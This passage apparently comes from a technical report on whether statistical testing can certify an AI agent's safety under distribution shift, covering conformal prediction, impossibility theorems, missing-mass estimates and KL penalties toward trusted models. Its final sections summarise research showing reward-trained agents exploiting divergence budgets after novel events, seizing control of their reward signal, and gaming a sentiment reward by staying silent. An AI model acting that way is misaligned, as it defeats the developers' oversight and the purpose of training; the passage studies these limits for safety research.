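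Such robustness can make the sets too large to be useful. Park and colleagues used the density ratio version as a baseline, dividing the target error by the largest weight. It kept errors within 10% on every shift, but on infographics and corrupted photographs it did so by listing every possible label. On sketches it listed 142 labels on average, compared with 40 for the method that used a weight interval for each example.

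### Data that drift

A total variation bound becomes more useful when the developer has reason to think that some calibration data are closer to deployment than others. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, gave each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. Recent examples might get higher weights than old ones. They proved that coverage falls short of its target by at most

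Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after the new example is swapped with example i. For independent examples, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two examples.

Suppose the agent's documents drift by 0.1% in total variation each day, and the developer has labelled ten a day for 300 days. With equal weights, the average calibration document is 150 days old, and the bound allows coverage to fall up to 30 percentage points below the target. If a document's weight halves with every ten days of age, the weighted average age is about 15 days and the shortfall is at most 3 points, but the effective sample size drops from 3,000 to about 290.

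Unlike importance weights, these weights don't correct for a particular shift, so the developer doesn't need to know its direction. They also don't weaken the guarantee if the data are exchangeable, because every d_i is then zero. On Australian electricity records, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target over a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted intervals stayed close to it.

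Barber and colleagues also proved a stronger version in which only the distribution of the scores matters. If customers start naming their files differently and the model ignores file names, this change to the documents doesn't affect the scores, so the guarantee loses nothing. In either version, the developer can't compute the bound without knowing the distances. Barber and colleagues say that anyone using the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of these distances is small.

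### What reweighting repairs

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested both covered and uncovered kinds of shift on CLINC, a dataset of user requests that a model must sort by intent. Some requests are out of scope, meaning no available intent fits them. A gate lets the model answer only when its confidence score is high enough, and the developer wants at least 90% of those answers to be correct.

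The researchers first raised the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25% in their usual evaluation data to 30%, while keeping the requests within each category the same. Precision at the old threshold, the share of answers that were correct, fell to 75.3%.

| Response to the shift | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with the exact shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

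Exact reweighting restored the precision, but the gate then rejected more than half of all requests. With estimated weights, it answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

They then simulated a conditional shift by turning some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Every input was as likely as before, so every importance weight based on inputs was exactly 1, and reweighting changed nothing. The same problem arises when a court has ordered the customer's log files preserved but the agent sees only the usual deletion request.

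Recalibrating on fresh labels helped. At 5% severity, it brought precision to 91.3%, and the gate answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold was certified in any repetition, so the gate answered nothing. Exact weights were available only because the researchers created all of these shifts themselves. A developer may not notice a small conditional shift until the system has acted on many requests.

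### Using unlabelled deployment data

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, proposed a method that needs only labelled calibration data and unlabelled inputs from deployment, with no description of the shift. The right label for a deployment input is unknown, but the model can score every possible label, and the right label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Across many inputs, the lowest scores and the highest scores form two distributions that bound the distribution of true scores. The method then chooses calibration weights that minimize an upper bound on the average loss of coverage across all possible coverage targets.

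A second version replaces the extremes with scores for labels drawn from the model's own predictions and labels drawn uniformly at random. These scores usually enclose the true distribution too, but this isn't guaranteed. Correia and Louizos tested both versions on wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam) and artificially corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), with 300 labelled and 300 unlabelled examples and a target coverage of 90%.

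| Data | No correction | Estimated importance weights | Version with extremes | Version with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 79.6% | 80.3% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Mild corruption | 78.7% | 84.0% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Moderate corruption | 58.7% | 71.7% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Severe corruption | 29.8% | 48.2% | 74.7% | 84.0% |

Both versions recovered much more coverage than estimated importance weights did. Coverage still fell short under severe corruption, and a developer without deployment labels couldn't detect the shortfall. Minimizing a bound on the average loss doesn't certify 90% coverage. Correia and Louizos also warn that the original calibration may do better than their weights when there is little or no shift. Their method needs a score for every possible answer, which is easy to get when the answers are twelve folders but not when they are free-form text.

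They describe the method as applicable to any kind of shift. But if only the outcomes change, the unlabelled inputs look the same as before, so the method chooses the same weights whether or not the shift has happened.

### Using labelled deployment data

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled sample from the deployment distribution. They train a second model, the audit model, on part of the sample to predict where the existing model will be wrong, and calibrate on the rest. Because the calibration data come from deployment, the ordinary exchangeability proof guarantees average coverage, even if the developer knows nothing about how deployment differs from the original data. The audit model makes the prediction sets larger where the existing model is unreliable.

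One test used images of tissue that might contain tumors. The existing model had learned from one hospital's images, and 10% of the deployment images came from another hospital. With 200 to 2,000 labelled deployment images, every method tested reached 90% coverage on average, because all of them calibrated on deployment data. Standard conformal prediction fell short of 90% on the images where the existing model was least reliable. The audited versions covered those images better with prediction sets of similar size. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the audit model can be poor when labels are very scarce. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer labels for each step.

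A small labelled sample isn't enough to certify a strict target, such as a failure rate of 0.1%. Certifying that rate would take as many fresh labels as the original test, and the developer can collect them only once the new distribution exists.

### Where a bound on the shift could come from

Unlabelled deployment data can more easily show that a shift is large than that it is small. If a classifier can tell test tasks from an equal number of deployment tasks with 55% accuracy, the total variation distance is at least about 10%, apart from sampling error. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so this is only a lower bound on the shift, and the guarantee requires an upper bound. An upper bound requires an assumption, such as the smoothness that Park and colleagues assume. Before a model is released, the only deployment data come from its predecessor, and customers may give the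 new model different work.

Past shifts could also provide a bound. Suppose the developer has measured how much the failure rate rose between testing and deployment for each of 19 earlier releases. If the next release is exchangeable with those, the chance that its rise exceeds the largest of them is at most 1 in 20, by the same rank argument that conformal prediction uses. Few developers have 19 comparable releases with well-measured failure rates. This approach also replaces the assumption that deployment resembles the test with the assumption that the next shift resembles earlier ones, which is least plausible for a successor with new abilities.

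The limit on the shift then has to come from judgment, and a developer who can't defend any particular limit can instead report how large a shift the guarantee would tolerate. With a tested limit of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the successor stays acceptable up to a total variation distance of 0.4%, a density ratio of 5 or a chi-squared divergence of 0.016. The move to half database tasks would only just satisfy the density ratio limit and would exceed the other two about a hundredfold.

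## Can a bounded shift include a situation nobody anticipated?

Suppose a payment service launches after the testers draw their sample, and 1% of the agent's tasks, or 10,000 a day, soon involve paying through it. The other 99% keep their old proportions. The payment tasks lie outside the test distribution's support, and most limits on the size of a shift hold only if no such tasks arrive.

### What each limit assumes

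Payment tasks have zero probability in the test distribution. Their importance weight divides by that probability, so no finite bound on the density ratio can include them. The chi-squared and KL divergences of deployment from test are also infinite, however small the share of new tasks. A developer who sets a finite limit on any of these three measures is therefore assuming that deployment will contain no tasks that had zero probability in testing.

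*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) notes that the problems it describes remain even if the test distribution gives every conceivable task some tiny probability. The table shows why, for a successor with a tested failure rate of 0.1%. In the last two columns, payment tasks had a probability of one in ten billion during the test.

| Measure | Shift if payment tasks were impossible in the test | Shift if they were one in ten billion | Worst-case failure rate, one in ten billion |
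|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | Infinite | 100 million | 100% |
| Chi-squared | Infinite | 1 million | 100% |
| KL | Infinite | 0.17 | 5.7% |
| Total variation | 1% | 1% | 1.1% |

Total variation gives the same answer in both cases, because it depends on how much probability has moved and not on where it went. But its worst case counts every payment task as a failure. If a share η of deployment is new and the tested rate is p, the limit is p + η, here 0.1% + 1%. That allows 11,000 failures a day instead of 1,000. (The exact worst case is 1.099%, since familiar tasks now make up only 99% of the total.)

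More testing lowers p but does not change η. To keep the overall limit at 0.1%, the developer needs a reason to believe that new tasks will make up less than 0.1% of deployment. If they make up 0.05%, the tested limit also has to be 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 tests with no failures.

The total variation distance between deployment and test is 100% when they have no situations in common. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a bound based on this distance is then vacuous. Their example of a new situation is a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019 and then received scans of patients with COVID-19. Gaps in coverage are typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning, according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019).

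The Wasserstein distance stays finite outside the support because it measures how far the new tasks are from the old ones. Suppose every payment task differs from every tested task by 30 words. The shift moves 1% of the probability that far, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 words. If the failure probability can rise by at most 1 percentage point per word, the overall failure probability is at most 0.1% + 0.3% = 0.4%. If it can rise by 4 points per word, 30 words are enough to turn certain success into certain failure, and the bound is no better than the one from total variation.

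A developer can't get the figure of 1 point per word from the sample. Tests can refute it by finding two similar tasks with very different failure rates, but they can't establish it for pages that nobody has tried. Word counts are also a poor guide to behavior. Adding "don't" to "delete the backups" changes one word but reverses the request, and experiments by Angell and colleagues showed that a paraphrase alone can make a harmful reply far more likely. A developer could choose a distance measure that fits the model better, but would still have to show that it predicts failures on tasks unlike the tested ones.

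Correia and Louizos avoid this assumption by measuring the distance between conformal scores instead of between tasks. They prove that the loss of coverage, averaged over all coverage targets, is at most the Wasserstein distance between the calibration and deployment scores multiplied by the peak density of the calibration scores. Computing this bound requires labelled deployment examples. Their label-free version still requires a sample of deployment inputs, so a developer can't compute either version before the service launches.

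### Two models that no test can separate

No statistical method can improve on the p + η limit without a further assumption. To see why, let S be the support of the test distribution, and suppose two models, A and B, respond to every input in S with the same probabilities. Each fails on a share p of test tasks. Outside S, A always behaves acceptably and B never does.

1. Every test input comes from S, so any set of test results is exactly as probable for A as for B.
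2. A statistical method turns test results into a reported limit. Since the results have the same distribution for both models, so does the limit.
3. If a share η of deployment lies outside S and the rest resembles the test, B's true failure rate is (1 − η)p + η. A method that is valid for every model at 95% confidence must report at least this much for B at least 95% of the time.
4. By step 2, the method must report at least this much for A just as often, although A's true rate is only (1 − η)p.

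With p = 0.1% and η = 1%, A fails on 0.099% of deployment tasks and B on 1.099%. The argument holds for any number of tests, even if the testers choose each one based on earlier results, as long as every test is within S. If A were the predecessor and B the successor, a head-to-head comparison on the test tasks would find no difference between them.

The proof covers only evidence from test behavior. Testers could distinguish A from B with a few runs on a payment page, if they knew to try one. The two networks must also differ in their weights, so analyzing how they work could in principle distinguish them.

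### Impossibility theorems

The models in this proof differ in what they do, whereas Ben-David and colleagues vary the right answer. They study domain adaptation, in which a learner gets labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from a target distribution, and has to label the target examples correctly.

In their simplest construction, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points. If the points are close together, any stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each distribution, so comparing the two interval by interval shows little difference. But they have no points in common, and the even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The learner's data is the same in both cases. Any classifier's error rates on the target in the two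 cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%. This is true even though the covariate shift assumption holds, since the same rule labels both distributions. By the same arithmetic, a developer who doesn't know which rule is right for the even points can't certify an error rate below 50% for an existing model.

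Reweighting can also make the error worse here. The paper describes two tasks that no learner can distinguish using the available data. Reweighting the examples toward the target brings the error close to zero in one task and close to 100% in the other.

Two assumptions together make adaptation possible: the source and target distributions must be close, as measured by the kinds of classifier the learner uses, and one of those classifiers must do well on both. The second assumption depends partly on the correct labels in the target, which the learner doesn't have. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even with a shared labelling rule and very strong further assumptions, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Much of that sample can be unlabelled target data, which is easier to collect, but before a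 release nobody has even unlabelled data from an unforeseen situation.

No-free-lunch theorems extend the argument to learning in general. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version by counting. Take functions that map the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and suppose we observe that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits just as well and gives 9. A record of similar problems doesn't help choose between them, because the same count applies to the sequence of problems. Every possible next problem fits the record, whatever the earlier ones were.

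The original theorems concern error on inputs outside the training set. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that a low error rate on a large training set, even with a simple class of models, doesn't imply a low error rate on other inputs. On those inputs, no learner does better than random guessing when its error is averaged over every possible set of right answers.

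Wolpert's theorem doesn't undermine ordinary testing, even though nearly every customer request differs from those in the test. Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, showed that if the test distribution is fixed in advance, the theorem applies only when that distribution has no overlap with the training distribution. Baxter compared this case to training a network on handwriting and asking it to recognize faces, and dismissed it as of little interest to machine learning, but it is the case the payment service faces.

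*Generalization to Unseen Cases* (Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, 2006) shows that a guarantee can extend to unseen inputs from the same source. If a new input has probability c of repeating one in the sample, the error rate on inputs that don't repeat is at most the overall error rate divided by 1 − c. A sample with few repeats is evidence that c is small. If all 3,000 of the developer's tasks are different, c is below about 4.5% at 95% confidence, by the paper's formula. The 0.1% limit then becomes about 0.105% for tasks that the testers never saw, with 90% confidence in the two limits together. Unfamiliar wording therefore barely weakens the guarantee, provided that the request comes from the same source.

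### How often will something new turn up?

The sample can also show how often new types of task will arrive from that source. Statisticians call the total probability of all types absent from a sample the missing mass. The standard estimate is

number of types seen exactly once / number of tasks in the sample

The Good-Turing estimator uses the share of sampled tasks whose type occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next task will be of a new type. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) credits the idea largely to Alan Turing. It works because a task whose type occurred only once would have been new to a sample made up of all the other tasks. The share of such tasks is therefore the share that would have been new to a sample one task smaller.

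Suppose the testers sort the 3,000 tasks into types and find 60 types that occur once. The estimate is 60/3,000, or 2%, so about 20,000 tasks a day will be of a type that the test didn't include. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate. With confidence 1 − γ, the error after N samples is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 3,000 tasks at 95% confidence, the margin is 9.3 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 11.3%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 257,000 tasks. The typical error is much smaller than the guaranteed margin. The worst-case risk in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) implies a root-mean-square error of about 1.4 points for 3,000 tasks. But when the missing mass is very small, an error of that size can be many times larger than the missing mass itself, and *Concentration inequalities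 in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids such relative errors for every distribution.

A developer may care more about new kinds of failure than about new kinds of task. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will contain a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing when it is low enough.

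The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the probability of a new kind of failure is below some value u. At the largest stake, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1 + u, and each session with one multiplies it by u. If the true probability is u or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. A gambler who reaches $20 can therefore reject, at 95% confidence, the claim that the probability is u or more. For u = 0.1%, this takes 2,998 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, almost the same number as the rule of three gives. Li and colleagues average over many stakes and starting times, so that the many discoveries early in testing don't wipe out the gambler's money.

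Old results remain useful because the probability of a new kind of failure can only fall as the list of known failures grows. In 1,000 simulated runs on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories, this probability fell slowly from about 15% to below 10%. Certifying that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Using a cheap judge and randomly checking it against true labels reduced the average number of true labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

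All these figures depend on how testers sort situations into types. The missing mass is zero if every task counts as the same type, and may be close to 100% if every distinct request is its own type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect on recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of situations with too few examples rose each time. With even finer sorting, about 95% of situations belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

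*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) counts an input as new if it is farther than a set distance from every earlier input, so the tester has to choose a distance instead of a set of types. The most useful grouping would put together tasks that the successor handles alike, but nobody knows which tasks those are in new situations.

A low missing mass doesn't limit failures on the new types when they arrive. It also excludes the payment service, which had probability zero when the testers drew the sample, so the 2% in the example is not an estimate of η. Li and colleagues extend their method to shifts with known, bounded importance weights, but write that if the failure probability could change arbitrarily, the problem would be "hopeless". For a rough figure for η, a developer could count how many of the predecessor's tasks last year involved something that didn't exist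 at its release, and assume that new things will keep appearing at the same rate.

### What could justify extrapolation

None of this is evidence that the successor will fail on payment pages. The proof with models A and B shows that test results can't rule out B, but gives no reason to think B is likely. People often extrapolate successfully, and Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. They see the challenge as finding assumptions that an expert can judge, that mathematicians can state precisely, and that are strong enough to yield a guarantee.

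*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls what is missing "structural generalization", meaning that success on the test reflects an underlying safety property and not just the particular test items. We have good reason to expect this of some machines. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes, for example, that a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive because it will behave much the same in many other situations. The paper argues that no one can assume this of AI agents, and that predicting their behavior takes evidence from a large variety of situations.

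Past performance in new situations is evidence of that kind. Suppose the developer finds 59 services that launched after the successor's training data ended, gives it one task from each, and sees no failures. If the next new service is an independent draw from the same source as those 59, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate for its tasks, at 95% confidence. If new services make up 1% of deployment, the overall limit falls from 1.1% to about 0.15%, at 90% confidence. But the developer has to show that the 59 services were new to the successor, which is difficult with a model trained on much of the internet. The developer also has to show that the next surprise will resemble past ones, and experience with new services is weak evidence about a court order or a new type of fraud.

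Another reason for optimism is that successful learners, unlike the no-free-lunch count, don't treat all functions as equally likely. Given the three observations above, nearly everyone guesses f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues defend an idealized learner that favors short programs, meaning those that are easy to specify using all the information already available. They prove that another predictor can beat this learner only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data. No computer can run the ideal learner, but they cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

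This helps explain why models often do well on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't bound a particular model's failure rate. To bound that rate, the developer would have to show that acceptable behavior on a payment page follows from a rule that is simple given what the successor has learned, and that training produced this rule rather than an equally simple one that also passes the tests. "Complete the customer's request" and "complete the request unless it would cause harm" are both short, and they require the same behavior on every task where no harm is possible. Accurate prediction isn't enough either, because an agent can foresee exactly what a payment will do and still make one it shouldn't.

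Invariance offers a more direct route to a guarantee. If the probability of failure depends only on certain features of a task, and the test covered the combinations of those features that appear in new tasks, then any remaining differences don't affect the probability of failure. The developer can sometimes design the system to meet these conditions. For example, instead of showing the agent a payment page, a separate program could pass it only the amount, the recipient and whether a manager has approved the payment. A new service would then produce inputs like those in the test, and importance weights could correct for any change in how common they are.

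For the guarantee to hold, the program must read the new page correctly and include everything that affects what the agent should do. If earlier services allowed refunds, the new one doesn't, and the program leaves this out, the agent will see a familiar input for which the tested behavior is now wrong. The construction with odd and even points has the same weakness. Merging each odd point with its even neighbor makes the two distributions identical, but the correct labels can still be opposite.

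When a developer can't enforce an invariance by design, knowledge of causes can justify claiming it. If the predecessor paid the wrong amount only when a page used a comma as the decimal mark, the developer can vary the decimal mark while holding everything else fixed, and check that it alone changes the successor's failure rate. The developer must then argue that the same mechanism operates on pages nobody has seen, and that these pages introduce no new cause of failure. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) lists causal models among the assumptions researchers use to justify adaptation. It notes that most of these assumptions are untestable in practice, and that few studies test them even in controlled settings where testing might be possible.

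## Does keeping a model close to a trusted one protect against new situations?

Developers already train new models with a penalty for behaving differently from an older one. This method doesn't seem to require them to list possible surprises in advance. If people trust the older model and the new one stays close to it, the new one might behave acceptably even on a payment page that nobody has tested.

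### The penalty and its guarantee

Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, so a model can earn a lot of it in ways the developer never intended. The standard remedy, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to train on

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

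The base model is usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the base model's, taken over the new model's outputs.

If the base model were itself trusted, the KL equation for bounded shifts would give a guarantee. Suppose the trusted model does something harmful in one run in a million. The new model's highest possible rate then depends on how far it may diverge over a whole run:

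| KL budget per run | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 76% |

Any finite limit on a model's KL divergence from a trusted model rules out actions the trusted model never takes, but the limit must be tight to ensure that actions the trusted model almost never takes stay rare. Prinster and colleagues cap the likelihood ratio between the two models, which is stricter and also bounds the KL divergence.

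The penalty also doesn't guarantee that training makes the model more useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light tails.

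### Staying close to an imitation

Often the developer trusts certain people, and the base model has only learned to predict what they would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed why this matters in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose the developer trains a base model on records of careful office staff, then turns it into the successor by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

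Training on the records keeps KL(staff ‖ base model) small. This penalizes the base model for giving a low probability to things the staff did, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things they never do. In a simple example, the only choice is whether to send a customer's files to an outside address. The staff never do, but the base model, which has seen a limited number of records, does 1% of the time. KL(staff ‖ base model) is then only 0.01 nats. If the successor copies the base model exactly, KL(successor ‖ base model) is zero, but KL(successor ‖ staff) is infinite because the successor sends files outside 1% of the time and the staff never do.

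### Little constraint in novel situations

The coin example shows that the guarantee can fail, and Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about how badly it fails when something new happens. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which favors short programs, like Ebtekar and colleagues' ideal learner. The imitator gives a weight to every program that could have produced the staff's actions. The weight starts at 2^(−b) for a program of b bits, then rises or falls depending on how well the program predicts the records.

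Suppose an event E happens for the first time, such as the appearance of a page from the new payment service. The theorem says that for any target score v below the best achievable, some policy is expected to score more than v from then on, while its divergence from the imitator, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something.

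- K(U) is the length of a program for the score that the agent maximizes. If the score is a sum of rewards, this program is very short.
- K(E) is the length of a program that recognizes the event. The bound is tightest for events that are simple to describe.
- K(vξ) is the length of a program for the target v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The policy uses this number to tell when its search has found a good enough plan. Since v is adjustable, we can choose one that makes the product a simple number, perhaps at some cost in score.
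- d is a fixed amount of code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

Nothing on the right depends on how careful the staff were or how long the agent will run. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Make a copy that behaves identically until E happens, and afterwards searches for high-scoring actions and takes them.
2. The copy is longer than the original by at most the sum above, which we can call Δ bits. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
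3. Before E, the original and the copy make the same predictions, so no record can favor one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. Adding up over all programs, the copies hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The divergence is at most Δ bits for the rest of the agent's life.

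The original and the copy are like models A and B in the earlier proof, which no test within the support could tell apart. An imitator that reasons correctly must allow for both possibilities, and an agent trained to maximize reward can exploit whichever gives it more reward. The agent can also imitate the staff until a suitable event occurs, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget.

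A high score is harmful only if the reward has a particular kind of flaw. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is capable enough to seize control of its own reward signal and can keep its reward near the maximum only by doing so.

The bound is also loose. Even a short search program is likely to take hundreds of bits. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the divergence could be as high as 693 nats, and the theorem leaves open whether a smaller budget would stop the agent. For a single run of 5,000 tokens, 693 nats is about 0.14 nats per token, which leaves room for a useful limit. Over a lifetime of a million tokens, it is about 0.0007 nats per token, a limit so tight that the successor would be almost identical to the base model. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for an agent that works continuously than for one that starts fresh with each task.

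### More data, or a different distance

More records of the staff help only because the events in them are no longer new, and the new events that remain take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. The number of bits needed to describe the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

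Their proof uses reaching step T as the new event. A round number like 10^100 takes few bits to describe, so there is always a later step with a simple description. But no real agent will reach step 10^100, and the result doesn't limit how long it can take for a simple new event to happen. As practical evidence that such events keep happening, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after their developers have collected enormous datasets.

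Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence gives even less protection, because moving 1% of probability to an action the staff never take counts the same as moving it to one they often take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the expected score, even if the base model imitates the staff perfectly. If the limit is 1%, then in 10,000 of its million daily runs the successor could follow a plan that no member of staff would ever consider.

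Their own proposal keeps the KL penalty but replaces the base model with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the base model. A small sentiment classifier scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

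An ordinary penalty per token didn't work well, because either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

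The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The first few silences used up most of the allowed divergence. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

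A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. But they are guessing about the training data and didn't measure it.

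GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's transcripts better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of pairwise comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. An agent's behavior can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is low.

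The experiment supports part of the argument, because the imitator left some probability on a simple behavior that people rarely show, and reinforcement learning found and amplified it. The theorem also relies on high-scoring behavior being simple because it scores highly, which the experiment doesn't show. No outside event triggered the change, since every conversation began with the same ordinary transcript. Cohen and colleagues write that the base model and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly. The conference version, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) under the same title, still describes current systems as too weak to show the exact failure.

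### Later evidence

The closest later results come from different experiments. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics until its score on a separate competition test peaked, then continued training with a KL penalty for moving away from that best version. When the penalty's weight, β, was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed a decline in the test score. When β was 1, the score stopped falling but also stopped improving. They attribute the decline to the direction in which the KL divergence is measured, because the penalty can stay small when a model concentrates on a few shortcuts that the base model already uses and drops everything else. This fits Cohen and colleagues' picture of reinforcement learning amplifying what the base model allows, although the harm here was lost accuracy.

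Other evidence is more favorable to the penalty. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a model on subtly harmful answers in one field, such as medicine. Such training tends to make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Without a penalty, 4% to 26% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the field. With a KL penalty toward the original model, 0.4% to 2.2% were. They computed the penalty only on the training data, so it restrained behavior well beyond the inputs they applied it to.

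But the original model already answered those unrelated questions well, so staying close to it was enough. The penalty also blocked some legitimate learning. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs, ordinary training raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, while training with the penalty left it at 1% or less. On questions in Faroese, which the original model couldn't answer at all, the penalty did no harm. Most of these figures come from single runs.

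### How well the assumptions fit actual training

Real base models are not ideal Bayesian imitators and can fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that neural networks imitating robot demonstrations became more certain of their predictions in situations far from the demonstrations, where they should have become less certain. A KL penalty toward such a network gives the agent little freedom to exploit, but keeps it close to a confident guess that may be wrong. Mixtral's tolerance of silence suggests that language models are closer to the open-minded ideal, at least for simple patterns.

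The theorem's limit on divergence from the trusted model is stricter than any used in ordinary training. It covers the agent's whole lifetime and every possible response from the world, whereas developers usually penalize the average divergence on training tasks and impose no limit after release. Even the stricter limit fails, which strengthens the theorem's negative conclusion.

Many developers have also weakened the penalty or dropped it. *DAPO* (2025) omits it for models that reason at length, on the grounds that they have to move far from the initial model anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it to save memory. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. However, *APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty learned to reason faster but did worse on general tests.

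*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) penalized the model in training for moving away from a base model, but periodically replaced that base model with the latest version of the model in training. This keeps each version close to the one before but sets no fixed limit on the distance from the original. If every stage lets an action become three times as likely, ten stages can make it 59,049 times as likely.

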